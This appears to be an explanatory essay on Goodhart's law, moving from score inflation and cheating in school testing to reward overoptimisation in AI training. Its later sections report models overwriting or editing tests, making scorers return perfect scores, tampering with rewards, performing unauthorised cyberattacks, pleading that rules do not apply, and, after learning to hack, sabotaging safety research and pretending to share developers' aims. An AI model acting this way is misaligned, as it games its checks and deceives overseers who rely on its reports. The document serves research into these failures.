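*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes several drawbacks of a separate audit test. There may be no suitable test for the subject and age group. Pupils may not try hard if they know the test doesn't count. Schools may also exclude different pupils from the audit test than from the accountability test, and these exclusions can change over time.

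Koretz and Béguin propose hiding audit questions in the live exam. Some would cover important topics that the exam normally leaves out, and others would cover familiar topics in an unfamiliar style. For example, a question on Pythagoras' theorem could give pupils a calculator and a triangle whose third side is not a whole number. Pupils who have only memorised the usual whole-number triangles would probably struggle with it.

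New York was a good place to try this because its maths scores were known to be inflated. In the first three years of its testing programme, eighth-grade scores rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over a four-year period spanning the same years. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes three pilots. One put six audit questions into each form of a separate trial of new questions. Another hid up to four in each form of the live exam. The third used questions on standards that the state had just begun to test.

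Audit questions may be harder than ordinary ones, so a low score on them doesn't prove inflation. Koretz and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was wider among pupils whom teachers had the most reason to coach. The clearest example was pupils who had scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before, since a small improvement would count towards their school's results. In many of the trials the gap was wider for these pupils, or in poorer schools, as the researchers had expected. A number of other trials showed no such pattern.

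The results were mixed partly because each pupil answered few audit questions and some samples were small. Still, a method that often misses severe inflation is not yet reliable. The pilots also could not show when the inflation began, because they compared groups of pupils at about the same time. A state could find out by including audit questions starting in an exam's first year and checking when scores on ordinary questions began to rise faster than scores on audit questions.

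### Bunching and improbable answers

Some kinds of gaming leave traces in the scores, so researchers can detect them without an audit measure. One such trace is bunching, in which too few results just miss a target and too many just meet it, as with England's altered ambulance times.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues found the same pattern in New York's Regents exams, with sharp breaks at the important marks of 55, 65 and 85. Pupils need these exams to graduate, and teachers marked them in their own schools. Andrews (2016), in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*, reports that markers had raised the scores of 40% of the pupils who had just missed a pass.

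Bunching helps researchers date the start of gaming because they can look for it in old records, year by year. But it reveals only gaming aimed at a threshold. A school that added five marks to every paper would leave the distribution as smooth as before. Bunching can also have a more innocent cause, such as markers who recheck papers just below the pass mark but not those just above it.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago pupils' test answers from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers had cheated. A teacher who changes answers in a hurry may fill in the same string of answers on many pupils' papers. A pupil guessing at six questions with four options each has a 1 in 4,096 chance of producing any particular string. Pupils who learned from the same teacher will share some right answers and some mistakes, so Jacob and Levitt checked whether each class's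 answers were more alike than expected. They also looked for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Jacob and Levitt looked for classes that had both suspicious answers and a jump in scores that disappeared the following year, because unusual answers alone could be a coincidence and a large gain alone could come from good teaching. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms a year. Cheating became more common in low-scoring classrooms after 1996, when the city began to hold back pupils and put schools on probation for poor results. Some cheating occurred before then, which is evidence against a completely honest period.

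In 2002 Jacob and Levitt helped Chicago retest selected classes under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected of cheating, but held up in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. This is strong evidence that the method can tell cheating from good teaching. However, it would miss a careful cheat, and it cannot detect coaching, because coached pupils write their own answers.

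### Telling gaming from other causes

A gap between a measure and its audit shows that at least one of them is flawed. Klein and colleagues quote Linn's warning that divergence "does not prove that NAEP is right and the state assessment is misleading". The two tests may cover different material. If Texas pupils had really improved at the state's curriculum, and NAEP gave more weight to other topics, state scores would have risen faster than NAEP scores without any gaming. Klein and colleagues reply by asking how different reading and maths in Texas could be from the same subjects in the rest of the country. That is a fair answer for a gap as large as Texas's, but not for an average gap of 0.05, which reardon and colleagues decline to attribute to any one cause.

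Low effort on the audit test distorts the comparison only if it changes over time. If pupils always try less hard on NAEP, their scores are too low, but the trend is unaffected. Changes in who takes the test can also distort it. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities and holding more pupils back, which may have inflated even its modest NAEP gains.

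Changed circumstances can look like gaming too. In Britain in the early 1970s, for example, comparing M3 with M1 would have correctly shown when M3 failed as a proxy, but the main cause was competition for deposits.

To identify the cause, researchers can check whether the gap is widest among the people with the most to gain. Koretz and colleagues cite research in which pupils near the pass mark made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones. If those pupils had merely received more good teaching, they should have improved on both.

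Looking at which test questions students improve on can also help reveal gaming. Better teaching of a topic should help students with unfamiliar questions on it, while coaching helps mainly with predictable ones. *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains* (Koretz and McCaffrey, 2005) explores a statistical check for questions that have become easier relative to the rest of the test. Reallocation of teaching time is harder to classify as real improvement or gaming, so researchers also have to ask what teachers spent less time on.

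The best evidence comes from removing the opportunity to game, as Chicago did with its supervised retests. If the gain disappears when someone else controls the test, changed circumstances probably don't explain it. Neither a gap in trends nor Courty and Marschke's before-and-after test for gaming can establish the cause by itself.

### Why audit measures wear out

An audit measure works because people have little reason to raise it, but they gain a reason once officials use it to judge whether scores are genuine. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because states publish their results and the public compares them.

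States can affect their NAEP results by excluding pupils. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but researchers questioned whether excluding pupils with disabilities explained the rise. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes a second analysis, which used the state test results of similar pupils to estimate how the excluded pupils would have done. With those estimates included, the gain was as large as first reported. Kentucky's improvement therefore held up, but this check relied on results from the state test, which NAEP was supposed to audit.

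Audit questions inside a live exam may become less useful faster. A topic appearing for the first time is a good check on whether teachers have neglected it, but by the next year they know it can come up. The same problem affects held-out checks on AI models if developers use the results to choose what to train next. Exam boards can slow this loss by keeping audit questions secret, replacing them often and giving each pupil only a few.

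If people learn to game the audit too, the gap stops growing. In the earlier example, suppose schools also start preparing pupils for the audit, and audit scores rise by 0.10 a year while pupils' learning still rises by only 0.03. A researcher who saw the two measures moving together again might conclude that the gaming had ended, when it had spread to the audit.

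## How does the gap between reward and goal develop in AI training?

AI training is easier to audit than a school system. Researchers can save copies of a model as it trains and score each copy on a second measure not used in training. This shows roughly when the reward and the goal begin to diverge.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a language model to write solutions to programming problems. The reward was the share of an incomplete set of software tests that each solution passed. They also ran a complete set of tests, which they never used in training. At first the two pass rates rose together. The rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 (a step is one round of updates) and then fell to 12%, while the rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%.

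### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern systematically in 2022. Paying people to judge every response would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgements, then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

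Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection are two ways to optimise against a proxy. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the policy. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged, but has it write n responses to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

To measure how far the optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence* from the starting model. This is zero at the start and grows as the system produces responses that the starting model would rarely have written. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives about 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model has a gold score of zero, the gold score R follows these curves:

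best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how fast further optimisation reduces the gains. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so optimising against them reduced the gains more slowly.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

best-of-n selection: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

reinforcement learning: α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

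Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run. The gold score peaks at d = e^1.5, about 4.5, and returns to its starting level at d = e^2.5, about 12.2. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so suppose it rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| d | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
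| 8 | 9.6 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 14.4 | 0.1 | 14.3 |

The gap between reward and goal is already 3.6 when the gold score peaks, so anyone who dates the proxy's failure from when the gold score starts to fall will date it too late.

With best-of-n selection, developers would rarely see more than the start of the decline. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at about 1,400 responses per prompt and falls back to zero only at about 200 billion.

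In reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. So d is roughly proportional to training time, and the curve also shows approximately how the run progressed. It is unreliable for the very beginning because the formula gives an infinite slope at d = 0.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. But both studies used another AI model to represent the goal, so the curves don't capture any difference between that model's judgements and what people want.

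### Why the goal turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the goal's, and the policy starts inside the solid, the score on the goal rises too. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the score on the goal.

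Suppose a response has room for twelve sentences, each of which either informs or reassures the reader. An informative sentence adds two points to the goal score, and a reassuring one adds one. The proxy score reverses these weights. Starting from an empty response, the fastest way to raise the proxy score is to add two reassuring sentences for every informative one. When the response is full, it has four informative and eight reassuring sentences, for a proxy score of 20 and a goal score of 16. The proxy score can then rise only if reassuring sentences replace informative ones. Each replacement adds a point to the proxy score and takes one from the goal score, until all twelve sentences are reassuring and the scores are 24 and 12.

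The scoring rules are the same before and after the turning point. The goal score falls because training can no longer improve both scores at once, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor has limited hours to divide between speed and care.

Karwowski and colleagues ran tests in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, and a fall was more likely when the proxy differed more from the goal. The percentage depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it does not estimate how often this happens in real AI systems. The tests do show that a proxy can be wrong without performance on the goal rising and then falling.

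A different explanation is based on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) start with regressional failure, where the measure is the sum of the goal and an independent error. When both are normally distributed, the goal keeps rising as the measure increases, but the measure gradually stops being useful for telling the top cases apart.

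With other distributions, the goal can level off as the measure rises. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, the goal averages 0.9 among cases that measure above 1, however far above 1 they are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection neither helps nor harms the goal.

In the strong version, selection harms the goal. This can happen when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, and when that tail is heavier than the goal's. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent response.

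A simple example gives a similar result. Suppose response quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy measures quality perfectly, except that it adds ten points for a quirk that appears in 1% of responses, regardless of their quality.

| Minimum proxy score | Average quality of selected responses | Share with the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 31% |
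| 3 | 0.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.0 | nearly 100% |

Moderate selection works well here, but strict selection is no better than choosing at random, because only responses with the quirk can score that highly.

In their 2025 extension, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still keeps rising as selection gets stricter. But in an example where the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest, strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter, so the size of the tail doesn't determine the damage by itself. Doubling the required score cuts the goal to about a quarter with one tail and to about a sixteenth with a lighter one.

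The geometric and heavy-tail explanations are compatible, because a policy could run out of real improvements to make and also find responses that the proxy badly overrates.

### Jumps as models get more capable

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, but performance on the true goal can also drop suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained policies of very different sizes on each reward. Five of the nine rewards led to policies that did badly on the true goal. In four of these cases, true performance dropped sharply once the policy passed a certain size, and the policy behaved in a qualitatively different way. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*.

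In one traffic task, the goal was to shorten commutes and the proxy was average speed. Small policies let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger policies stopped it on the ramp. For example, if ten cars, including the controlled one, all travel at 20 metres a second when it merges, the other nine might travel at 25 when it stays on the ramp. Stopping it would then raise the average speed from 20 to 22.5 metres a second, but its passengers would never finish their commute.

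These jumps appeared between separately trained policies of different sizes, so they do not show that the proxy tracks the goal early in a single run and then stops. Pan and colleagues varied the length of training only in the Atari game, where the proxy and the goal moved together at first, and further training then lowered performance on the goal. If more capable models can find an exploit sooner, the early period when the proxy tracks the goal may get shorter as models improve.

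Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size. Their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The studies may differ because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, or because the rewards were different. A learned reward model probably has many small errors that a policy can exploit little by little, whereas a policy either can or cannot work out that stopping one car speeds up the rest.

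### When hacking begins within a run

*Reward hacking* is behaviour by a trained AI system that earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. When it starts depends on the definition. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit may be present from the beginning, or may raise the proxy without making the work any worse, so the first step at which the proxy rises and the goal falls may not mark the start. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the start by requiring both a gap between the rewards and visible use of a shortcut. Because hacking can emerge gradually, it tries twelve pairs of thresholds and reports a range of starting points. These also varied a lot between the six kinds of hacking it studied.

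Beigi and colleagues say sustained hacking began when, at two checks in a row, at least a quarter of solutions passed the incomplete tests but failed almost all of the complete ones. This happened near step 164, about 60 steps after performance on the complete tests peaked. Between those points, more and more solutions passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones, like the work of students who were taught only the topics on the exam. Outright hacking then took over, reaching about 65% of solutions.

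In AI training, this run is the closest match to the claim that proxies fail in stages. But in one example from the run, the model used an exploit at step 40, so hacking started before it became common at step 164.

A model that had already learned to hack could relearn it much faster. Beigi and colleagues took a copy of the model that hacked in 40% of its solutions and trained it on the complete tests for 80 steps, which cut the rate to 3%. When they restored the incomplete tests, hacking passed the 25% threshold again within 22 steps.

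Other runs have no honest stage at the beginning. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small language models overwrite the tests that checked their code, without suggesting it. Both models often tried this from the first step, but most attempts failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the new tests. After about ten steps, the models mostly solved the problems honestly. From about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, but now wrote ones that any solution would pass. This pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model. Counting only successful hacks would date the start of hacking to about step 25, although the attempts began at the first step.

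Wu and Tang think the models returned to hacking because they got too little reward from solving problems honestly. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, the honest period got shorter. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to hacking. This is good evidence for their explanation, since they changed the honest reward directly.

Hacking can also be common before reinforcement learning starts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker accepted 69.5% of a model's answers at the start, but only 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of training, it accepted 99.4%, and only 2.2% were correct. The model had already been through *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model to imitate example answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking increased after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning in all three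 models it compared. The length of the honest period therefore depends on when one starts counting, as it does with ambulance targets.

### What brings the start forward

A model learns an exploit sooner if some of its responses contain it before training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden extra reward for using a particular word.

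| Rewarded word | Share of stories using it before training | Steps until half used it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Even "Tuesday" was in almost half the stories by step 100, when the experiment ended. A rare exploit may therefore just take longer to become common. But the rewarded words were arbitrary and using them took no skill, so exploits that require planning may behave differently.

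In related experiments, use of the rewarded word stayed near zero for a while, then rose to about half of responses over roughly 20 steps. Steady growth can produce a rise like this, which looks like a sudden discovery. Suppose one response in 10,000 uses an exploit and each training step raises the odds by 20%. The share of responses using the exploit stays below 5% for 34 steps and reaches 50% 16 steps later.

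Prime Intellect also found that the difficulty of the legitimate task affected how quickly hacking spread. Half the responses used the rewarded word after 38 steps when the task was nearly impossible, after 47 when it was so easy that the model had nothing left to gain, and after 58 to 77 when the model could keep improving gradually. Like Wu and Tang's results, this suggests that hacking spreads fastest when honest work offers little further reward.

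*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the largest collection of training runs that record when hacking took over. It covers 325 runs in which small models were trained on coding problems, and it counts hacking as having taken over when at least half of the responses in a step were hacks. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach this point sooner, because other features of the training also mattered. Hacking took over sooner when the model saw easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hardest problems, on which correct solutions are rare, until the end.

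The hack also took over sooner when the model wrote more responses to each problem. Training can reinforce a hack only after one has appeared, and more responses make that more likely at each step. If one response in 1,000 is a hack and each step uses 16 problems, a step has a 23% chance of including at least one hack with 16 responses per problem, and a 64% chance with 64 responses per problem.

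Chance makes the dates uncertain even under identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the typical starting date in five others, they were off by 24% on average. A simulator they fitted to ten runs of a smaller model had an error of 11%.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Deng and colleagues' forecasts are evidence against this as a general claim, but Deng's team already knew the loophole, could detect its use and had earlier runs on the same problems. Developers have none of these advantages when they face an exploit nobody has thought of, and Maier and colleagues' argument is much stronger in that case.

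Reward hacking doesn't always take over, and the decline in quality can be slight. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, even with 26 types of exploit available. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one AI model scored the responses during training and a panel of three stronger models audited them. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for a policy with 7 billion parameters and at step 200 for one with 14 billion, but for one with 32 billion it was highest at the final checkpoint, step 400. Choosing a checkpoint by the training score instead of the panel score lowered the panel score by less than 2%.

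Most of these experiments used small models and loopholes that researchers had planted or left open on purpose. They show that events can happen in several orders, but not how often each order occurs when developers try to close every loophole they know of.

### Matching the phases to kinds of failure

| Phase | What researchers have measured | Proposed kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise, but the proxy rises faster | The gap between them | Regressional or causal |
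| The goal flattens and falls smoothly | The peak and the decline | Extremal |
| An exploit spreads rapidly | The share of responses that use it | Causal or adversarial |

The middle column of this table contains measurements, and the last column interprets them. Gao and colleagues attribute the early gap mainly to regressional failure, and treat the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the size of that failure. But causal failure would look much the same in their data, for example if the reward model had learned to favour long answers because informative ones tend to be long.

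They attribute most of the later decline, and so most of β, to extremal failure. As training continues, the policy's responses become less like the ones the proxy was trained on, so the proxy scores them less accurately. This is plausible, particularly because β was smaller for larger proxy models, which probably score unfamiliar responses more reliably.

The shape of the curve can't confirm this explanation, though. In the ten-point quirk example, the goal falls even though the proxy's errors are equally common in good and bad responses. In the example of the twelve sentences, it falls without any change in how the proxy scores them. A more direct test would check whether the proxy's accuracy drops on responses that differ more from its training data.

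Exploits are harder to classify because the label depends on the actor's role, as it does with the teacher who alters test scores. When a policy rewrites a software test, the failure is causal if the policy is only the developer's tool, and adversarial if it is an agent with its own aims.

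## Do trained AI systems game measures as people do?

A teacher who drills pupils on likely exam questions already wants something, such as a promotion, and has worked out that high scores will help. Training can lead an AI system to game a measure without any such aim, because gradient updates strengthen whatever behavior scored well. Natural selection similarly made some moths look like tree bark without the moths knowing that birds hunt by sight.

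The contrast is not absolute, since past rewards also shape people's habits. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people learn from feedback while they act, whereas a model whose training has ended only acts. This difference makes it easier, at least in principle, to separate what training did to a model from what the model now pursues.

### Does reward become an aim?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained policy usually won't be trying to get reward. Reward strengthens some of the policy's behaviour, but the policy may end up pursuing something else. For example, a robot rewarded for tidying rooms might come to seek tidy rooms, or might pick up anything on a floor, and it could do either without pursuing reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues study models that do pursue reward, but they accept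 that a model can reliably earn reward without representing it.

In the same year, Cotra made a more alarming forecast in *Without specific countermeasures*, warning that training one powerful neural network on a wide variety of tasks using human feedback would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific precautions. In 2023 Joe Carlsmith examined whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. Both worried that a capable policy will model its *grader*, the person or program that assigns the reward, and aim for a high score. Højmark and colleagues explain that training might favour such a policy because tracking the grader works under almost any reward. The policy might pursue the score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from modifying it.

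The two sides are now closer. Turner still holds that most reported reward hacking consists of finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and doesn't show that a model wants reward. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model was nudged towards changing its own reward function but did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen any reasoning that uses the idea.

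More recent models do sometimes interfere with their scores. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model made a scoring system always return perfect scores, but two cases don't establish a general aim.

A model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the job well whenever the grader rewards good work. Three tests can help distinguish them. If a model games a measure as a person does, it should change its behaviour when it receives information that the measure has changed, before it receives any new reward. Its behaviour should also depend on whether it predicts that it will be scored. Hacking learned on one task should carry over to others, although a habit could also spread to similar tasks.

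### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Italian scientists passed the first of these tests when they began citing themselves more often soon after a decree made citations count. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran a similar test on copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

Telling a model in a prompt what its grader wants is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version, the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other version swapped these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on either party's preference, and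 this extra training did not reward the model for following either one.

The opposing party was necessary because models tended to assume that everyone agreed. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. A model that follows the grader's preference might likewise be assuming that users share it, unless the documents rule this out.

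The researchers measured the grader's influence as follows:

gap = log-odds of a style when the grader prefers it − log-odds of that style when the grader prefers the alternative

The odds are the share of programs that use the style divided by the share that don't, so a style that appears in 75% of programs has odds of 3. Logarithms make it possible to compare common styles with rare ones. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late copies of o3, whichever party the documents set against the grader. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other.

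In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

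The change in the documents roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late copy's odds by about 68. In both versions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A second experiment, on falsifying records, showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that the late copy's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader. It also fits the staging claim, because the dependence was weak at first and grew with training. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and on some of these the increase was small or uncertain. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early copy break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the late copy was simply better at absorbing the documents,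 along with several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the results.

They also tested the method on models they had trained to please one party. The method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse this.

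Finally, they examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. The grader's preference between two ways of writing a list shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points. After the model learned to edit tests, the shift was 86 points. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. A narrow habit of editing tests can't easily explain this, because the documents didn't mention editing tests and list style has nothing to do with editing them.

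### Does it matter whether a model expects a score?

Anthropic took 80 environments that it knew to be hackable from its production training and trained a large Claude model on them. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", would take long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward. But the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode, meaning the task it was working on.

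*RL creates split personas* quotes Anthropic's description of a reward-hacking model. The model did what it believed would earn reward, even when this was deceptive or against its developer's wishes. When nothing suggested a reward or a grader, it appeared to behave well. A person might similarly game a measure at work and ignore it elsewhere.

*RL creates split personas* offers another explanation. Training may create several personas that appear in different settings, instead of one that works out what each grader wants. A model that learned to hack in coding environments would then hack wherever a task looked like one of them, even if it had no view about who was scoring it. Both explanations predict that behaviour will depend on the setting, but they differ on what happens when only the grader's preference changes. A single persona that tries to please graders should adapt, while one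 with fixed habits should not. The o3 results therefore favour grader-pleasing on those tasks, though a persona could also include a habit of working out what the grader wants. *RL creates split personas* leaves open which explanation is better.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represented easier-to-hack environments differently from harder-to-hack ones, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that the representation contributed to the model's behaviour and reward, although suppressing it may also have disrupted other things.

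Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8 could tell real user data from artificial copies 79% of the time, up from 68% for its predecessor. Anthropic reported that this greater awareness did not affect the model's behaviour.

### What models write about graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about scoring. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines the same o3 training run. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning that goes beyond the scenario in the task to consider scoring or oversight. Metagaming became more common during training, on both safety tests and hard engineering tasks. On the safety tests, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that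 it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no such tests.

On one test, the model's metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain why it wrote more about graders. It also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whatever might be scoring it. In one response it wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

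Such remarks are ambiguous, even though they look like a confession. "Reward" may just mean doing well, or the model may be repeating what it has read about AI systems. More reasoning about scoring also did not always lead to worse behaviour. On one test the model wrote more and more about oversight, while its rate of misbehaviour stayed high with no significant net change. Successful reward hacking was also very rare throughout this part of the run, even as this reasoning increased. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

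The reason a model gives for an action may also be an excuse rather than the cause. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models to follow a set of written rules, then rewarded them for breaking the rule against helping with serious harm. In 92% of the harmful answers they gave by the end, the models' reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply. The figure was 34% for a model that had received the same rewards but no training in the rules. The reward had produced the excuse along with the behaviour.

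A model's silence about grading is not reliable evidence of good motives. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 copies wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but ended 39–42% with an action aimed at the grader. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

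Later training can make metagaming less visible in a model's written reasoning. Between the end of the stage that OpenAI studied and o3's release, metagaming on a test about falsifying records fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing its reasoning down. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses, though these figures come from different models.

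### Does hacking carry over to other tasks?

Khursheed and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in coding environments with loopholes. They tested it on new programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by hacking or by writing special cases. The training raised its hacking rate on these problems from 3% to 38%, but raised it only slightly on a second set of programming problems and on short written tasks in which the model was told how to game the score. Models that had first learned a rule against gaming evaluations still learned to hack in code, but they continued to hack less than the original model on the written tasks. Hacking therefore carried over most to tasks that resembled the training, as one would expect of a habit.

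Models can learn to hack after little exposure to it. *Countdown-Code* found that they did so when just 1% of the examples they imitated during fine-tuning contained hacks. Reinforcement learning then spread the behaviour to other kinds of task. Developers may find it hard to remove every opportunity to hack. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to training environments during a single run, some for tasks that leaked their answers and others for broken tasks.

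In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much wider carry-over. They used reinforcement learning to train models on hackable coding environments from Anthropic's production training, and gave the models hints about possible hacks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to hack also started reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims, though none of this would have earned reward on a coding problem.

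The most reliable remedy that Anthropic tried was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The models still hacked, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that hacking against instructions makes a model more like the kind of character that would do so, and that hacking with permission does not have this effect.

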